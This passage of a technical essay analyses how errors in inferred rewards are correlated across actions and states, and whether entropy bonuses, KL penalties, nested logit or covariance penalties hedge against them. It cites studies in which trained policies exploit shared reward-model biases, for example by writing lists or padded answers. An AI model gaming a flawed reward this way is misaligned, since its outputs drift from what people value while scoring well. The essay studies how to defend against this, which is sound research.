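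One objection, which also applies to the entropy bonus, is that the set of errors for which the policy is optimal may not be realistic. But people can measure average error under the reference, whereas they can only assume a value for the exponential budget, and that is a real advantage. Another objection is that the people in charge will be tempted to keep lowering q, because each small reduction makes the agent more useful and seems to add little risk. A value of q derived from a measurement may be harder to argue with than one somebody made up, but it doesn't remove the temptation.

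Rare disasters also make the measurement difficult. Suppose that overrating averages 0.05 but can be as high as 50. With 10,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, requires a margin of 0.61 for 95% confidence. At q = 0.01, the designer's upper bound on the expected loss would then be about 66, which is uninformative because overrating cannot exceed 50.

More examples would shrink the margin, but they wouldn't correct mistakes in the examples themselves. A held-out test compares the reward model's scores with human labels. If the same people labelled the training data and they overrate confident answers, the model can show almost no measured error while overrating every confident answer the agent might give.

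## Why errors in an inferred reward tend to be shared between actions

A reward model that overrates one confident answer will probably overrate others, because it scores them all by features they share. Almost any inferred reward has a similar problem, because people can judge only a small fraction of the possible actions. The learner has to generalise to the rest, and a mistake in the generalisation affects every action it covers.

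### A reward built from features

The simplest case is a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let φ(a) be the list of an action's features, such as the length and courtesy of an answer, and let w be the list of true weights. If the inferred weights are w + δ, the reward error is

Δ(a) = (w + δ)·φ(a) − w·φ(a) = δ·φ(a)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Two actions with similar features therefore have similar errors, whatever δ turns out to be.

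To describe all the actions at once, write each action's features as one row of a matrix Φ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors in the weights. The covariance matrix of the reward errors is then

ΦΣΦᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Suppose there are three answers, each scored from 0 to 2 for length and for courtesy. The errors in the two weights are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 each. The formula gives these covariances:

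| Answer (length, courtesy) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (2, 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| C (0, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The errors of the two long answers, A and B, have a correlation of 0.89, while those of A and C are uncorrelated. If the weight on length is 0.5 too high, the inferred reward overrates A and B by 1 each and has no error for C. The error in the *difference* between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1.41 for A and C. So the learner is fairly reliable about which long answer is better, but much less so about whether to give a long answer at all.

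Adding more answers doesn't add independent errors. With two features, the two entries of δ determine the error of every answer, even if there are a thousand. In this example, Δ(B) is always Δ(A) + ½Δ(C). For the errors to be fully independent, each action would need its own feature, as in a lookup table where the learner estimates each action's reward from separate data.

The errors in the weights can also be correlated. If the long answers in the training data were usually courteous, the data don't show which feature people liked, and the learner will tend to overrate one and underrate the other. If the two weight errors have a correlation of −0.8, A and B still err in the same direction, but the errors of A and C also have a correlation of −0.8, so when A is overrated, C is probably underrated.

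### Measurements on neural reward models

A neural reward model typically computes features and then takes a weighted sum of them in its last layer, so errors in that layer's weights behave exactly as described above. Small errors in the earlier layers approximately follow the same formula, with each action's features replaced by the sensitivity of its score to each of the model's parameters. This approximation doesn't determine how much the errors cluster, because a large model has so many parameters.

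The best recent evidence comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. One test added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before an answer and left the answer unchanged. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it. When the phrase came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

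They also compared concise correct answers to arithmetic problems, averaging 171 words, with padded versions averaging 477. An older model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, scored them lower, so the error had changed sign but long answers still shared it.

Fein and colleagues then looked for a direction in each model's final hidden layer that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This substantially reduced the biases about length, hedging and the order of answers, and it also worked on data unlike the examples used to find the direction. We would expect this under the feature account if one badly weighted feature causes the error. But removing a direction didn't work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' writing styles. Those errors still affect many answers at once,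 though no single weight seems to explain them.

Shared errors can do more harm than scattered errors of the same frequency. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares two ways of giving a language model wrong rewards on the same fraction of its answers. One assigned the wrong rewards at random. The other applied the same rule to every prompt, giving wrong rewards to the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The rule made the errors on different prompts at least 30 times as coherent, as measured by how far they push training in the same direction. These errors were artificial, however. An off-the-shelf reward model in the same comparison also had preferences that held across prompts, but with large batches it pushed training in very nearly the right direction (0.982, where 1 is perfect agreement).

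### Omitted features and unfamiliar situations

More data shrinks Σ and the errors described so far, but it doesn't help if the learner has left out a feature that people care about. Suppose people value useful points at 1 each, and every extra 100 words in the training data brings one more useful point. A learner that measures only length will infer a reward of 1 per 100 words, which is right on average in that data. If the agent then adds 500 words of padding to an answer, the inferred reward overrates that answer by 5, along with every other answer that has as much padding. Another million examples like the training data would shrink Σ further without correcting this error.

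In general, let the true reward be w·φ(a) + vψ(a), where ψ is the omitted feature and v its weight. If ψ is close to b·φ in the training data, the learner adds vb to its other weights, and the error is

Δ(a) = v(b·φ(a) − ψ(a))

The error in the inferred reward is small for actions that resemble the training data, so a held-out test won't reveal it. For other actions, each error is a multiple of the same unknown number v.

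The lava in *Inverse Reward Design* is an extreme version of this problem, since every route across it shared the same unknown error.

Reward models can also share errors when they score text unlike anything in their training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of five reward models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, then trained language models against them. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the average of the five reward models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the five models individually. In a summarising task, the summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training led to outputs on which all the reward models extrapolated wrongly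 in the same way.

In this experiment, the reward models' errors were correlated with one another, and each model's errors were also correlated across all the answers written as lists. Neither correlation implies the other in general. For example, two models could share a thousand mistakes that are unrelated to each other. A feature that every model overrates produces both correlations, and averaging the models does not remove the error.

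Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

In their tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56. The true ρ may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by all four. They also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all the models rate some lists highly, either the lists are good or all the models are wrong, and the scores are the same in both cases.

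Choosing models from different sources should reduce shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

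### Errors that change nothing

Some shared errors are harmless, such as a constant added to every action's reward when there is only one state. In the feature account, the error in comparing two actions is δ·(φ(a) − φ(b)), so an error in a feature's weight cancels when both actions have the same value for that feature. For example, if all the available answers are equally long, a wrong weight on length doesn't affect the choice between them.

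With many states, a larger family of changes is harmless. *Potential-based shaping* picks any number Φ(s) for each state (unrelated to the feature matrix) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the γΦ(s′) gained on entering a state cancels the −Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Raising every reward in one state by c would attract the agent to that state, as discussed earlier. Shaping avoids this by subtracting γc from the reward for entering it. Adding c to every reward is also shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in all states, provided that the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts.

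*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a theorem about which changes to a reward preserve the ranking of all policies. Only three kinds do: shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same.

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change a hard policy, but it does change a soft policy with a fixed temperature. In the two-action example, doubling the rewards of 2 and 1 raises the first action's probability from 0.73 to 0.88 at α = 1. Shaping and averaging over outcomes leave both kinds of policy unchanged.

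Harmless errors can also distort measurements. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a reward model can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Eddie Landesberg in which a judge's overall correlation with human labels badly overstated its ability to pick the best of four answers, because differences between prompts dominated the correlation. A test of reward errors should therefore compare actions within a state.

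### A wrong model of the demonstrator

A learner that infers rewards from demonstrations also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to their choices. The usual assumptions are that the person acts optimally or follows a soft policy. Skalse and Abate ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the assumption is slightly wrong.

They measure the distance with a *STARC metric*. For each reward function, they consider all the versions that differ only by shaping or by rearranging rewards among outcomes, and take the smallest one, treating the rewards as the coordinates of a vector. They then scale it to length 1, so that multiplying the rewards makes no difference. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between the resulting vectors. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank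 them in opposite ways. A small distance guarantees low regret, while a large one means that some choice based on the wrong reward would be costly. (Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula two orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 between two vectors of length 1 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.)

Their main results are that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible if the learner is even slightly wrong about the person's discount γ, or if it is wrong about how actions lead to next states. This is because shaping is harmless only at the right discount. Suppose a person can reach a goal directly or through a middle state, and compare two candidate rewards. The second adds 90 for entering the middle state and subtracts 100 for leaving it. For a person with γ = 0.90 the changes cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so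 the learner can't tell from their behaviour which candidate is right. At γ = 0.95, the route through the middle is 5 worse under the second candidate. Making both changes a hundred times larger makes it 500 worse, enough to outweigh everything else in the reward. The two candidates can then be almost 1 apart, so any reward the learner infers must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

A grid world shows what can happen when the learner is wrong about the effects of actions. On a slippery grid, the action "right" leads straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome averages 1, but so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. A person on the slippery grid would treat the two rewards as equivalent. On a grid without slipping, the first favours going right and the second penalises it. The error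 is then the same in every square.

Slightly misreading the person's behaviour can have a similar effect. At α = 1, a soft demonstrator takes the first of two actions 50.25% of the time if the rewards are 0.01 and 0, and 49.75% of the time if they are swapped. Mistaking one frequency for the other reverses the inferred preference. Choosing the wrong action here loses only 0.01 of reward, but Skalse and Abate prove that fixing the rewards' overall size doesn't restore the guarantee.

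These results show that mild mistakes can cause large errors, not that they usually do. A single pair of rewards is enough to disprove a guarantee, even a contrived pair with bonuses and penalties in the thousands. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out such rewards in advance, but this helps only if the true reward is among those that remain, and it won't be if it depends on a feature that was omitted.

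Some mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless. A learner that assumes the wrong temperature still ranks policies correctly. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator still finds the best policy if the real demonstrator gives every action some probability and the best actions the most, though this isn't enough to get a soft policy right.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan found that this mistake can be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If the person didn't know about a class of actions, a learner that assumes the person avoided them out of dislike will underrate every action in the class.

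### Three patterns for testing soft policies

A simple model of the reward errors in one state is

Δ(a) = c + g(a) + u(a)

where c is common to all actions, g(a) is the same for every action in a group, and u(a) is independent for each action. Using one part at a time, with a variance of 1, gives three patterns to test:

| Pattern | Typical error in comparing two actions in the same group | Typical error in comparing actions from different groups |
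|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Common to all actions | 0 | 0 |
| Shared within groups | 0 | 1.41 |

Independent errors are a reasonable model for a lookup table, which stores each action's reward separately, and the Gumbel argument for soft policies relies on them. An error common to all actions is useful as a check because it shouldn't change any policy's choices. Errors shared within groups best match the measurements on length, hedging and lists, where an inferred reward misjudges a whole class of answers together.

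Real groups overlap, as B does with both A and C in the example, so a test should also include correlations between 0 and 1. The number of actions in each group also matters, because a soft policy gives more total probability to a larger group. The maximum size of the errors is a separate question from their correlation.

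## Does spreading over actions help when their errors are correlated?

Spreading probability over several actions averages out the reward errors specific to each action, but not the error they share. How much the shared error matters depends less on the strength of the correlation than on whether some available action is free of that error. If only a few actions are, a soft policy will rarely take them.

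### The variance of the average error

Take one state with k actions whose inferred rewards are almost tied, so that spreading costs next to nothing. Suppose each action's error has mean 0 and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. The usual rule for the variance of a sum gives the variance of the policy's average error, Σ π(a) Δ(a), as

σ²[Σ π(a)² + c(1 − Σ π(a)²)]

If the policy spreads evenly, Σ π(a)² is 1/k and the variance is

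σ²(c + (1 − c)/k)

For ten actions with normally distributed errors:

| Correlation c | Variance of the average error | Chance that the average overrating exceeds 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | less than one in a billion |
| 0.5 | 0.55σ² | 0.35% |
| 0.9 | 0.91σ² | 1.8% |
| 1, or a hard policy | σ² | 2.3% |

More actions don't help much once the errors are correlated. However large k is, the variance never falls below cσ², so at c = 0.5 a thousand actions give less protection than two with independent errors. (This is the formula that Afrin and Shihab use for averaging several reward models, with actions in place of models.)

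If the actions aren't tied, spreading also lowers the agent's expected inferred reward. In the example with inferred rewards of 2 and 1, the soft policy at α = 1 gives up 0.27 of inferred reward, whether or not the errors are correlated. The standard deviation of its average error falls from σ to 0.78σ if the errors are independent, but only to 0.98σ if c = 0.9.

These variances are for an average over many draws under the same inferred reward. A single draw has the full variance σ² whatever the correlation, because the agent takes one action and incurs that action's whole error. With ten tied actions and c = 0.5, the average over ten draws has a variance of 0.595σ², close to the limit of 0.55σ². Spreading doesn't change the expected reward, since every action's error has the same mean, so the calculation matters only to someone who cares about variance or bad cases.

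### When every action has the same error

Spreading is somewhat more useful at c = 0.9 than the figure of 0.91σ² suggests. As in the optimizer's-curse example, equally correlated errors consist of a common part, with variance cσ², and a separate part for each action, with variance (1 − c)σ². The common part shifts every policy's return equally, so no policy can hedge against it, but it also doesn't change which policy is best.

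Only the separate parts of the errors can mislead the agent, and spreading over ten actions removes nine tenths of their variance whatever the correlation c. These parts also shrink as c rises. The error in comparing two actions has a standard deviation of 1.41σ when c = 0 and 0.45σ when c = 0.9, so an agent with highly correlated errors can trust its ranking more. Higher correlation is therefore a reason to worry less about the hard policy and to expect less from the soft one.

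All this holds only if the error is common to every action, including doing nothing. Suppose ten actions each have an inferred reward of 1, and doing nothing has a known reward of 0. If the inferred reward overrates all ten actions by 1.5, each is truly worth −0.5 and the agent should do nothing. At α = 1, the soft policy still takes one of the ten 96% of the time, so its expected true reward is −0.48, barely better than the hard policy's −0.50.

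### Ninety-nine near-copies and one exception

A more extreme version has 100 actions with equal inferred rewards. Ninety-nine of them are near-copies that share a single error, and one stands apart with an independent error of the same variance. A soft policy takes each action 1% of the time, at any temperature, so the group gets 99%. The variance of its average error is

(0.99² + 0.01²)σ² = 0.98σ²

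A policy that chose the group half the time and the exception the other half would have the same inferred reward and a variance of 0.50σ².

Entropy is a poor measure of hedging here. The soft policy has the highest entropy possible with 100 actions, 4.61, but reduces the variance by only 2%. A policy that chooses with equal probability between one of the near-copies and the exception has an entropy of only 0.69 but reduces the variance by half.

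Measuring only the average correlation also isn't enough to tell whether the soft policy is doing as well as possible or could easily be improved. In this example, the correlation averaged over all pairs of actions is 0.98, because 98% of the pairs lie inside the group. If every pair instead had a correlation of 0.98, the soft policy would again have a variance of 0.98σ², but no policy could do better.

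The number of copies can also outweigh a difference in inferred reward. Suppose the exception scores 2 higher than the others. At α = 1, the soft policy takes it only 7% of the time, so its expected inferred reward is 1.86 lower than the hard policy's, and the variance is still 0.87σ². The exception would have to score log 99 ≈ 4.60 higher to get half of the probability.

The earlier two-action example gets worse in the same way. When the first action was truly worth −2 instead of 2, the soft policy earned −1.19 and the hard policy −2. If the first action comes in 99 versions, all with the same error in their inferred reward, the soft policy earns −1.99, so it loses almost all of its protection even though the agent's real options haven't changed.

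### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists have known about this problem since 1960, when Gérard Debreu raised it in a review of Duncan Luce's book on individual choice. In the usual version, a traveller is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's rule, adding an option never changes the odds between the others, so each bus gets a third and the probability of driving falls from a half to a third. One would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to share the rest.

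The soft policy has this property because of its exponential form, and it is close to being the only rule that does. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out the argument, most of which goes back to Luce. Suppose the odds between any two actions depend only on the difference in their values, through some function ψ. With three actions, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. So

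ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If better actions must also get more probability, the only solutions are exponentials, so the rule is a soft policy. Requiring the odds between two actions not to depend on the other available actions therefore leads to a soft policy, which has the problem with copied actions at every temperature.

Pitis points out that a soft policy lets a designer add or remove actions without recalibrating the agent's preferences among the others, which is convenient when the agent's abilities keep changing. But he finds this property compelling only when the actions are independent. His counterexample is a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which paraphrase one another. The soft policy gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one different response 9%. The example is realistic, because almost anything a language model could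 say has many paraphrases.

Duplicates can also distort the inferred reward. Pitis cites a 2023 result by Xu and colleagues that a reward model fitted under the Bradley–Terry assumption can misrank responses when the candidates include many near-duplicates of one kind. The group that gets extra probability because of its size may then also have an unreliable score.

People don't seem to choose this way. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked participants to pick a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good route on the left and one on the right, 47.5% chose the left. Other participants saw a version with two more routes on the right that were just as short. Luce's rule predicts that the left share would fall to 23%, but it was 41%. Only 37 people saw the second version, which is too few to tell whether the extra routes had a modest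 effect or none, but enough to reject the large effect that Luce's rule predicts. This is evidence about how well soft policies model people and doesn't show how well they would work as policies for an agent.

### Nested logit

McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, called the need for practical models of choice without this property "pressing". His *nested logit* of 1978 is the best-known fix. It sorts the actions into groups, picks a group and then picks an action within it. Ransom's course slides, *Lecture 5 GEV*, introduce it as a way to avoid the red-bus problem.

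Each group has a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Within the group, the policy is an ordinary soft policy at the lower temperature λα. The group as a whole then competes with the others in proportion to

(Σ exp(r(a)/(λα)))^λ

where the sum runs over the actions in the group. If λ = 1 for all groups, this is the plain soft policy. If 99 actions tie with one exception, the group's share is

99^λ/(99^λ + 1)

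which is 99% at λ = 1, 91% at λ = 0.5 and 50% in the limit as λ goes to 0. In that limit, the policy takes the highest-scoring action in each group and runs the ordinary soft policy on the winners. This is sensible when errors inside a group are shared, because the inferred reward is then reliable about which member is best and unreliable only about the group.

The plain soft policy chooses each action with the probability that it is the best under independent Gumbel errors. Nested logit with parameter λ does the same for Gumbel errors that have a correlation of 1 − λ² within a group and 0 between groups, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a within-group correlation of 0.75.

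But the probability that an action is the best isn't the right weight for a hedge, and the difference can be large. In the example with 99 similar actions and one exception, all tied, one can calculate the group's share under each rule and the resulting variance as a multiple of σ²:

| Correlation inside the group | Plain soft policy | Nested logit | Smallest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|
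| 0 | 99% (0.01) | 99% (0.01) | 99% (0.01) |
| 0.5 | 99% (0.50) | 96% (0.47) | 66% (0.34) |
| 0.75 | 99% (0.74) | 91% (0.63) | 57% (0.43) |
| 0.99 | 99% (0.97) | 61% (0.52) | 50% (0.50) |
| 1 | 99% (0.98) | 50% (0.50) | 50% (0.50) |

At a correlation of 0.75, nested logit gives the group 91% of the probability because each of its 99 actions still has a partly separate chance of being the best. But the average of 99 errors with that correlation has barely less variance than a single error, so the group should get only 57% if the goal is to reduce variance. Nested logit fully corrects the hedge only when the errors within the group are almost perfectly correlated.

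Real groups also overlap, which a simple sorting can't express. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a model that allows correlation among the alternatives and drops the independence restriction. McFadden reported that calculating the choice probabilities for jointly normal errors was then easy with three options, demanding with four or five, and impractical with more. He also mentioned a method of Charles Manski's that avoided the integrals by simulating the errors many times and counting how often each option was best.

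An agent that uses Thompson sampling doesn't need to count copies of an action if its belief includes the correlations. Perfect copies always get the same sampled reward, so the agent chooses them, in total, as often as it would choose one alone. Pitis lists Thompson sampling among the rules that violate Luce's property, and with near-copies the violation is an advantage. But Thompson sampling still chooses each action with the probability that it is best, so, like nested logit, it doesn't minimise variance.

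### How many overrated actions the adversary's budget covers

The theorem about an adversarial reward doesn't mention probabilities or correlations, but it can still say something about shared errors, because its budget limits how many actions the inferred reward can overrate at once. Suppose the inferred reward overrates k of the A actions by the same amount and is right about the others. Putting these errors into the budget and solving for the amount gives a maximum of

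α log[1 + (A/k)(exp(ε/α) − 1)]

With 100 actions and ε = 0.1, this comes to:

| α | One action overrated | Ten overrated | All hundred overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2.44 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 6.96 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| very large | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |

For a given ε, the guarantee covers only smaller errors when more actions share them. With α = 1 and ε = 0.1, it covers an error of up to 2.44 in a single action, but only up to 0.72 in each of ten actions. To cover an error of 2.44 in all ten, the designer would have to raise ε to 0.72, which lowers the guaranteed reward by 0.62.

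A higher temperature doesn't change this much. It moves the budget from a limit on the largest error towards a limit on the average error. Ashlag and colleagues prove this for the entropy of the states an agent visits, and expect the same for ordinary policy entropy. The formula above confirms their expectation for this pattern of errors. Raising the temperature helps most when the error is concentrated in a few actions. The error allowed in one action rises a hundredfold between the first row and the last, but the allowance can never exceed 1 for an error shared by ten actions, or 0.10 for an error in all hundred.

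(Underrating the remaining actions can buy the adversary some more room. Even if it underrates them without limit, ten actions can be overrated by at most 2.40 at α = 1, and one by at most 4.71.)

The budget also doesn't depend on which actions share the error. Ten near-copies of one answer count the same as ten unrelated answers, because relabelling the actions doesn't change the average of the exponentials. A designer who knows that long answers tend to go wrong together can't express that by adjusting α or ε. The guarantee does cover the error in the last column, but the soft policy gives no extra protection there, because an error common to all actions lowers every policy's true reward by 0.10.

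### Changing the reference policy

Defenders of soft policies can reply that this objection applies only to a uniform reference policy, and that the analysis by Brekelmans and colleagues allows any other. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between the group of 99 and the exception, a soft policy relative to that reference does the same when the inferred rewards tie. The variance falls to 0.50σ², and the formula is otherwise unchanged.

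This is a good reply to the problem of copies, but it changes what the guarantee covers by less than one might hope. If the inferred reward is right about everything else, the guarantee covers a shared overrating of up to α log[1 + (exp(ε/α) − 1)/w] for a set of actions with total reference probability w. With α = 1 and the budget ε held at 0.1, moving from the uniform reference to one split evenly between the group and the exception raises this limit from 0.10 to 0.19 for the group and lowers it from 2.44 to 0.19 for the exception. The protection is then balanced, but it is not large for either.

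The designer has to know in advance which actions belong together, but not how large the errors are or which group the reward overrates. Using past human behaviour as the reference avoids having to list the groups by hand, and paraphrases then get only as much total probability as people gave them. But human behaviour wasn't designed as a hedge, so if people almost always chose from one group, the reference will put almost all its probability there.

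A reference policy doesn't correct the reward either. Suppose an agent's reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, as in the preference data of Eisenstein and colleagues, and all answers are equally good, but the inferred reward overrates every list by 3. At α = 1, the agent will write lists 64% of the time. The reference keeps the number of possible lists from affecting this result, but the error they share still makes the agent write lists more often.

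### Entropy over groups or features

Another reply is to keep the entropy bonus but stop counting every action separately. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for the variety of the next states it reaches. If two of three actions lead to the same place, an agent that maximises action entropy goes there two thirds of the time, and theirs goes there half the time. Their bonus for an action replaces −log π(a) with

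−log[π(a) + total probability of the other actions with the same result]

so the copies count as one action. In a single decision where the groups are the possible results, maximising reward plus this entropy gives the same policy as nested logit with λ near 0.

The agent has to find out which actions have the same result. Baram and colleagues train a predictor to guess, from the states before and after a step, which action the agent took, so they don't need a full model of the environment. If two actions could both explain the same step, they are redundant. They report that this worked in a maze with many duplicates of the action "right", and on standard video-game and robot-control benchmarks. They aimed to improve exploration and didn't test errors in the reward.

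Having the same result is too narrow a criterion for identifying actions with correlated reward errors. A reward model may overrate two long answers for the same reason, even though they are different pieces of text and so lead to different next states. Baram and colleagues prove that the entropy they propose equals ordinary action entropy when every action leads to a different state in a deterministic environment, so it would not help with the long answers.

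Grouping answers more broadly helps only if the groups match the sets of answers that share an error. Suppose there are two topics, each with nine long answers and one short one, all tied, and the inferred reward has one error shared by all long answers and an independent one shared by all short answers. A policy that splits its probability evenly between topics, and then evenly among the answers on each topic, still gives a long answer 90% of the time. The variance is 0.82σ², the same as with no grouping, while grouping by length would reduce it to 0.50σ².

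Bobu and colleagues use a method that doesn't require sorting options into distinct groups. They divide each option's exponentiated reward by the sum of its similarities to all the options, including itself, where similarity depends on the distance between their features. With 99 exact copies, each copy's weight falls by a factor of 99, and the copies together get half of the probability.

They proposed this as a model of human choice, but a calculation suggests that it could also work well as a hedge. Suppose the similarity between two actions is set equal to the correlation of their errors. In the example with 99 similar actions, the odds of the group against the exception are then 99/(1 + 98c), where c is the correlation inside the group. When the inferred rewards tie, this is exactly the split that minimises the variance, and it reproduces the last column of the nested-logit comparison.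 (It is exact here because the groups are independent and the actions within each one are interchangeable. With overlapping groups it would be an approximation.)

To use the method, the designer needs the right features, a measure of similarity and a *bandwidth*, which sets how far apart two options can be and still count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically from how the options cluster in feature space. Because this clustering doesn't measure errors in the inferred reward, an agent using the method as a hedge would have to set the bandwidth from evidence about those errors. Features that the designer left out are a harder problem. If the inferred reward and the similarity measure both leave out padding, the method has no way to identify padded answers as similar.

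### Penalising the covariance directly

If the worry is about correlated errors, the most direct reply is to put the correlations into the objective. Let K(a, b) be the estimated covariance of the errors of actions a and b, with the variances on the diagonal. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − (η/2) Σ Σ π(a) π(b) K(a, b)

where the double sum is the variance of the policy's average error and η says how much the designer minds it. Investors use the same trade-off to choose a portfolio of shares.

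In the example with 99 perfect copies, suppose the group's inferred reward is higher than the exception's by g. Setting the derivative to zero gives the group a share of

1/2 + g/(2ησ²)

up to a maximum of 1. With g = 1, σ² = 1 and η = 2, the share is 75%, however many copies there are. The soft policy at α = 1 gives the group 73% if it contains one action and 99.6% if it contains 99.

With this penalty, an error common to all actions also has no effect on the policy, as it should. Such an error adds the same number to every entry of K, which adds only a constant to the double sum because the probabilities sum to 1.

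If the inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, the covariance of the errors in the weights determines the covariance for every pair of actions, so the pairs don't have to be estimated separately. Take the earlier three answers, with length and courtesy scores of (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2). Suppose they have the same inferred reward and the errors in the two weights are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An even spread over the three answers has a variance of 0.69. Choosing the first and third half the time each gives the smallest possible variance, 0.50. The second answer gets no probability because its errors are correlated with those of both the others. An entropy bonus would never exclude the second answer, since a soft policy gives every action some probability and tied actions the same amount.

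The covariance penalty requires more knowledge than the other two replies. The designer has to supply η, a variance for each action and a correlation for each pair, or the equivalent for features. If the estimates are wrong, the agent may give up inferred reward without reducing the variance. For instance, if the designer assumes that the group and the exception have independent errors but they in fact share one, splitting between them leaves the variance at σ².

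One way to estimate K is to train several reward models and see how their scores vary together. This should detect errors from limited data or chance in training, but not an error that all the models share, such as the overrating of lists described earlier. The estimated covariance would be too small for the actions affected by a shared error, so a policy that avoids estimated variance wouldn't avoid them. Comparing the models' scores with careful human judgments on a varied sample of answers could reveal some of these errors, if the sample includes the kinds of answers they affect, such as lists.

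## Errors shared across states, and regularisers built for them

An agent that randomises its actions in every state can still spend nearly all its time in states where the inferred reward has the same error. Over many steps, a soft policy may even favour these states, because the entropy bonus rewards having many ways to act, regardless of how few separate errors affect them.

### A route with ten forks

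Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes, each ten steps long and with the same total inferred reward. The plain route offers one action at each step. The branching route offers two, but both earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. Without discounting, each fork adds α log 2 to the soft value, so the branching route is worth

10 α log 2 ≈ 6.93α

more than the plain one. The agent therefore prefers it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 at any temperature.

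This is the one-state problem of duplicated actions, but it grows much faster. One spare action per step can turn a single route into 1,024 copies, and any error in the inferred reward for one copy applies to all of them. If the inferred reward overrates the branching route by 5, the soft policy loses almost 5 on average, while an agent that chose between the two routes by coin toss would lose 2.5.

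Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty from a uniform reference fixes this case, because the penalty subtracts α log 2 at each fork and the routes tie again. But it creates the opposite problem when one action at each fork continues along the route and the other leads to disaster. An agent with the KL penalty then loses α log 2 at each fork where it reliably takes the right action, so it prefers the plain route by 1,024 to 1. An agent with the entropy bonus would be indifferent. Neither regulariser measures how much of the agent's reward depends on any one error, which is what matters for hedging.

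### Rectangular and coupled uncertainty

Whether it helps to visit more states depends on how the imagined adversary's errors are limited. Uncertainty about the reward is *rectangular* if each state has its own limit, and *coupled* if one limit covers all the states.

Suppose there are 100 states. Under a rectangular limit of 1 per state, the adversary can lower the reward by 1 everywhere, so an agent loses 1 per step whether it stays in one state or divides its time evenly among all 100. Under a coupled limit, where the squares of the errors can add up to at most 1, the adversary can lower one state's reward by 1 or every state's by 0.1. The agent that stays in one state can still lose 1 per step, but the one that divides its time loses at most 0.1. Visiting more states protects the agent only if a larger error in one state limits the errors possible in others.

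Researchers have mostly used rectangular sets because they make the calculations manageable. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) point out that robust planning is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, and that rectangularity has no other practical justification. They also prove that the usual method, which works out the worst case one state at a time, gives the wrong answer for a coupled set because it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing it. This in effect lets the adversary use its whole budget again in every state, so in the example the method would assume a loss of 1 in all 100 states.

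The policy-entropy theorem is no exception, even though it sets a single budget for all states, because that budget weights each state by how often the policy visits it. An error in a state that the agent visits twice as often does twice the damage but also uses twice as much of the budget, so the frequency cancels out. The worst error for an action, α log(A π(a|s)) + ε, therefore depends only on how likely the agent is to take that action in that state, not on how often it visits the state.

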